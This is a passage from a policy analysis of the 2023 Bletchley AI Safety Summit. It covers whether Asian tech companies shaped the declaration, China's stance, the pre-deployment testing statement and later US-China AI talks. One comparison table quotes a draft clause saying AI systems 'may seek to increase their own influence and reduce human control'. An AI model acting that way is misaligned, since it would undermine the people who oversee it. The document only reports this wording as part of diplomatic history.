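The South Korean government was already paying for national models through a competition launched in June 2025, which aimed for at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. Naver's cloud business was one of the five initial teams. By September 2026 the government was reviewing whether to hold the final evaluation (Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Days later it announced a separate frontier project worth 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion. It planned to spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 Nvidia processors and the rest on training data, and participating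 companies would have to match the investment (Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*).

The new project's stated aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open models. This does not fully address Ha's worry, because anyone can already download those models, and a Korean equivalent would not replace a more capable American model if South Korea lost access to it. The project would be more useful if Chinese developers stopped releasing their best models openly.

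## What the companies' presence had to do with the Bletchley Declaration

The Bletchley Declaration was an agreement among 28 countries and the European Union, and no company signed it. Governments settled the wording before the summit opened, so the five Asian companies could have influenced it only before then, and there is no published evidence that they did.

### What the governments agreed

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) begins with the benefits of AI and with familiar harms such as bias, loss of privacy and deceptive content. It then turns to frontier AI, where the attending governments shared Britain's two main worries, misuse and loss of control. They were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepted that "serious, even catastrophic, harm" was possible. They agreed that these risks arose partly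 because nobody fully understood what the models could do.

The declaration's main clause about companies gives developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, which they should meet through safety testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". The governments also encouraged "all relevant actors" to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce harmful capabilities, but did not oblige them to be. The openness only has to be "context-appropriate", so a company could publish very little and argue that its context required no more.

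It is also unclear whether the clause applied to any of the five Asian companies in 2023. Chinese and Korean language models may not have been advanced enough to count as frontier AI. The governments also included narrow AI that could cause harm, but they probably did not mean systems like Sony's car-racing agent.

The governments mostly promised to cooperate. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop safety policies in their own countries, support an international network of researchers, and meet again in 2024. They twice allowed for differences "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which left each government to decide how far to go. The declaration is not binding, and it includes no penalties and no body to monitor compliance.

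### Could the companies have shaped the text?

James and Suleiman (2023) reported in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* that Britain published the declaration on the opening day. Gale and Xing (2023) wrote in *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* that the governments had agreed it before the opening. Nothing a company said at the roundtables could therefore have changed it. The UK government published the points delegates made there in separate summaries, as chair of the summit and not as its own policy.

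The text was well advanced two weeks earlier. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, described a draft dated 16 October, which officials hoped to finalise by 25 October. The clause on developers' responsibility was already there. The passages they quoted differ from the published text in several places:

| Draft of 16 October | Declaration of 1 November |
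|---|---|
| AI "must be" safe and responsible | AI "should be" safe and responsible |
| "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |
| "potentially dangerous capabilities" | "potentially harmful capabilities" |
| AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |

These changes softened the draft, and the last was the largest because it removed the suggestion that an AI system might itself seek influence. Any of the governments could have asked for the changes, and a text that so many governments must accept tends to lose its stronger wording anyway. Milligan and Deutsch described only one negotiating position, that of the European Commission, which wanted the agreement to fit the EU's own AI legislation.

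Britain had circulated the draft to "attendees", which could mean companies as well as governments. If the five Asian companies received it, they had about nine days to comment. But the softer wording is not good evidence of company lobbying, because the clause on developers kept the phrase "particularly strong responsibility", and the published version mentions testing and evaluations, which the quoted draft sentence does not.

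Companies could also have given their views during the consultation before the summit. Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, the prime minister's two representatives, began talks in early September with countries and "a number of leading frontier AI organisations", according to the UK government. Officials and their partners also held 24 events, including a roundtable with chief executives and senior managers. The last of the four official workshops took place on 25 October, the day by which officials hoped to have the final wording.

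The UK government's summary of this consultation does not mention Alibaba, Tencent, Naver, Samsung or Sony. That omission means little by itself, because the summary names no AI developers and reports all views anonymously. The events were also meant mainly to gather "domestic voices", so companies based in Seoul or Hangzhou were not the obvious audience.

The safety policies published before the summit are a better clue to which companies Britain meant by leading frontier organisations. Britain had encouraged such organisations to publish them, and UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the seven that did: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Britain may have asked Asian companies too and received nothing. More probably, its closest discussions were with these seven, all of which were American or American-owned.

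The five companies could also have tried to influence the declaration through their own governments, since China, Japan and South Korea all agreed to it. Companies as large as Samsung and Alibaba can usually put their views to ministers, but no published evidence shows that any of the five tried to do so about the declaration.

Another of the summit's results was planned before the companies arrived. The documents that Milligan and Deutsch saw included a British plan for an expert panel to produce an annual report on the science of AI safety. On 2 November Sunak announced that every country had committed to nominate experts, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would chair the first report.

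### Wu Zhaohui's speech

The Chinese government's position is easier to compare with the declaration, because Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui spoke publicly at the opening plenary. He said that AI must always remain "under human control" and proposed a system for testing and assessing AI by level of risk (RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023)). Coulter, Sandle and James reported for Reuters that he also claimed "equal rights to develop and use AI" for all countries, regardless of size, and wanted AI technologies released to the public "on open source terms". Gale and Xing add that he called for the Global South to have more say in how the world governs AI.

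Some of this resembles the declaration. The governments were worried about losing control of AI, suggested that countries might classify risks, and supported policies to help developing countries build their AI capacity. But they wrote of "appropriate human oversight", which is weaker than permanent human control. Helping a developing country to use AI is also different from giving it more say over the rules. The declaration does not mention equal rights to develop AI or the open release of models.

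Even where Wu and the declaration agree, China may not have been the reason. Classifying AI by risk was also the basis of the EU's planned AI Act, which the European Commission was keen to protect. Wu spoke of a "people-centred approach" and the declaration calls for "human-centric" AI, but "human-centric" was already in the draft dated 16 October. According to Xinhua, the Chinese delegation promoted Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative at the summit, but Beijing had launched it two days after the date of that draft. Chinese diplomats may have made the same points privately before the launch, so the dates do not rule out Chinese influence.

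Bill Drexel, the think-tank researcher who doubted the summit had changed much, thought two parts of the speech hinted at tensions with the United States. He told Henshall that the claim of a right to develop AI alluded to American restrictions on chip exports. He also noted that China benefited from the open release of models just as some people in the West were turning against it for fear of misuse.

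Alibaba also practiced open release. This was probably the point in Wu's speech closest to the business of any of the five companies, and the governments left it out of the declaration.

### The safety testing statement

Companies did put their names to something on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is the chair's statement of what the leaders' session agreed about testing new AI models. It lists these participants:

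- **Governments:** Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.
- **Companies:** Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

No Asian company took part in the session, although three Asian governments did. All ten company names also appear among the 40 industry entries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit confirmed governments and organisations*. If Google and Google DeepMind count as one, the ten names make nine developers, which matches the separate invitation list of nine that Clifford described. The five Asian companies seem to have missed the session because Britain did not invite them, not because they rejected the plan.

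The participants agreed that frontier models need testing before and after release for risks to national security, public safety and society. Developers would remain responsible for testing their own models. Governments would also ensure that outsiders evaluated the frontier models developed in their countries, and planned to share the results, where they safely could, with countries where those models would be used. Britain contributed a new AI Safety Institute, a government body that would test models and research their safety.

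It is less clear what the companies promised. In the statement they "recognised the importance" of working with governments on testing. A week later the technology department told UK Parliament that the companies had agreed to support independent testing of the next versions of their models. This is a firmer promise, but it is the government's paraphrase.

The plan could still affect companies that had no part in it. South Korea accepted that governments have a growing role in arranging outside tests of frontier models developed in their countries, so if Naver or Samsung built one, the South Korean government would be expected to have it tested. The same would apply to Sony in Japan. (Naver and Samsung made their own safety pledges in Seoul six months later.) No such arrangement covered Alibaba and Tencent, because China was not a participant in the plan. But the statement preserves each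 government's responsibility to protect its citizens from models used in its country, wherever the developer is based, so a participating government could still examine a Chinese model.

### China on the second day

China's absence from the statement added to the questions about Wu's second day. He spent it out of public view, in Donelan's session for all the countries. On the first day, Oliver Dowden had told Bloomberg TV that some sessions were for like-minded countries, "so it might not be appropriate for China to join". Reuters reported in *China took part in leaders AI meeting* that Wu was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph on the second day. When a journalist asked Sunak why he had excluded China, Sunak did not answer directly, but said he had achieved the outcome he wanted, with China engaged in the process.

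Wu's ministry said he had been present. When Reuters asked why he had not appeared in public, the ministry referred the news agency to the British government, whose spokesperson would not comment on individual countries. The ministry also declined to say why China had not agreed to the testing plan. Reuters mentioned speculation that Britain wanted to present a united front, and added that protocol may have been a factor, since Wu was junior to other attendees, including the American vice president.

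Sunak's group discussed testing without China present, so China may never have had the chance to back or reject the plan. No source shows that Britain offered China the text, and Britain was unlikely to seek China's agreement in a session designed to exclude it.

Beijing might have refused anyway. The plan involved working with governments that had "aligned interests" to test models for national security risks, and few participants would have described China as one of those governments.

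### What China has done since

Liz Truss had predicted that China would not abide by anything it agreed at the summit. According to an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, this "may well be true", but Britain was still right to invite China. Her prediction is difficult to test because the declaration contains few commitments that a country could break. A government that keeps talking to others, supports some safety research and develops some policy of its own has arguably done what it promised.

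On 15 November 2023, two weeks after the summit, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in San Francisco and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #5* noted that the official Chinese account listed AI first among the areas of cooperation, while the American one listed it third. Concordia AI thought the order might reflect how much each side cared about it. The American account mentioned the risks of "advanced AI systems", but it was not clear when the talks would take place or what they would cover.

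Chinese officials and former officials have also treated the declaration as part of their country's record. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu Ying cited China's signature alongside a resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, which China had led through the United Nations General Assembly in July 2024. As a former vice foreign minister, she had good reason to present that record favourably.

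In February 2025 she became a leading figure in the new China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, studied the association through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. They argue that the presence of prominent Chinese AI figures at Bletchley Park helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, as did other international efforts. After the summit, a group of well-connected experts worked to create a body that could represent the country abroad.

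The association is more modest than its British counterpart. It does not appear to test models itself, though some of its members do, including CAICT, the think tank behind the safety commitments that Alibaba and Tencent signed in December 2024. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. They describe the members as universities, state-backed research centres and groups under the industry ministry. Since no companies are among them, any influence the summit had on Chinese policy probably came more through academics and officials than through Alibaba or Tencent.

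By 2026 China was holding talks with both Britain and the United States. MLex reported that officials from several Chinese ministries, including the science ministry that Wu's delegation had come from, had met British counterparts and agreed to stay in touch about global AI governance. President Donald Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), and the two countries agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials quoted in Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) thought the talks would give Washington a better view of China's advances and weaknesses, which is a reason to talk that does not depend on trusting Beijing.

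Xi has also repeated much of what Wu said in 2023. In a 2026 speech, he warned of losing control of AI and wanted to ensure that it "is always under human control", almost exactly Wu's words. The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American research institute that wants governments to agree on limits to AI. The memo collects statements that show China's willingness to cooperate, so it is not a balanced survey of Chinese policy.

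Wu's call for developing countries to have a greater say has led to the World AI Cooperation Organization. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes it as a Shanghai-based body that aims to help the Global South with AI infrastructure and skills. It has 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy. China has continued to cooperate on AI, as it promised at Bletchley Park, but partly through an organisation that most of the like-minded countries have not joined.

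Open release is less settled. Xi again supported it in 2026, and the heads of Chinese AI laboratories told Asia Society that they were under no government pressure to stop publishing their models. But there were reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced models. Such restrictions would not breach the declaration, which does not mention open release, but they would be hard to reconcile with Wu's speech.

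In September 2026 the United States and China again discussed setting up a channel for their shared concerns about AI (Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026)). After Xi and Trump met that month, Washington announced that they had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). A Chinese spokesperson said only that China was willing to "maintain exchanges" through talks between the governments (Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). This was at least the third announcement of such talks since Bletchley Park, which suggests that the two governments want to meet but is weaker evidence that they have settled anything.
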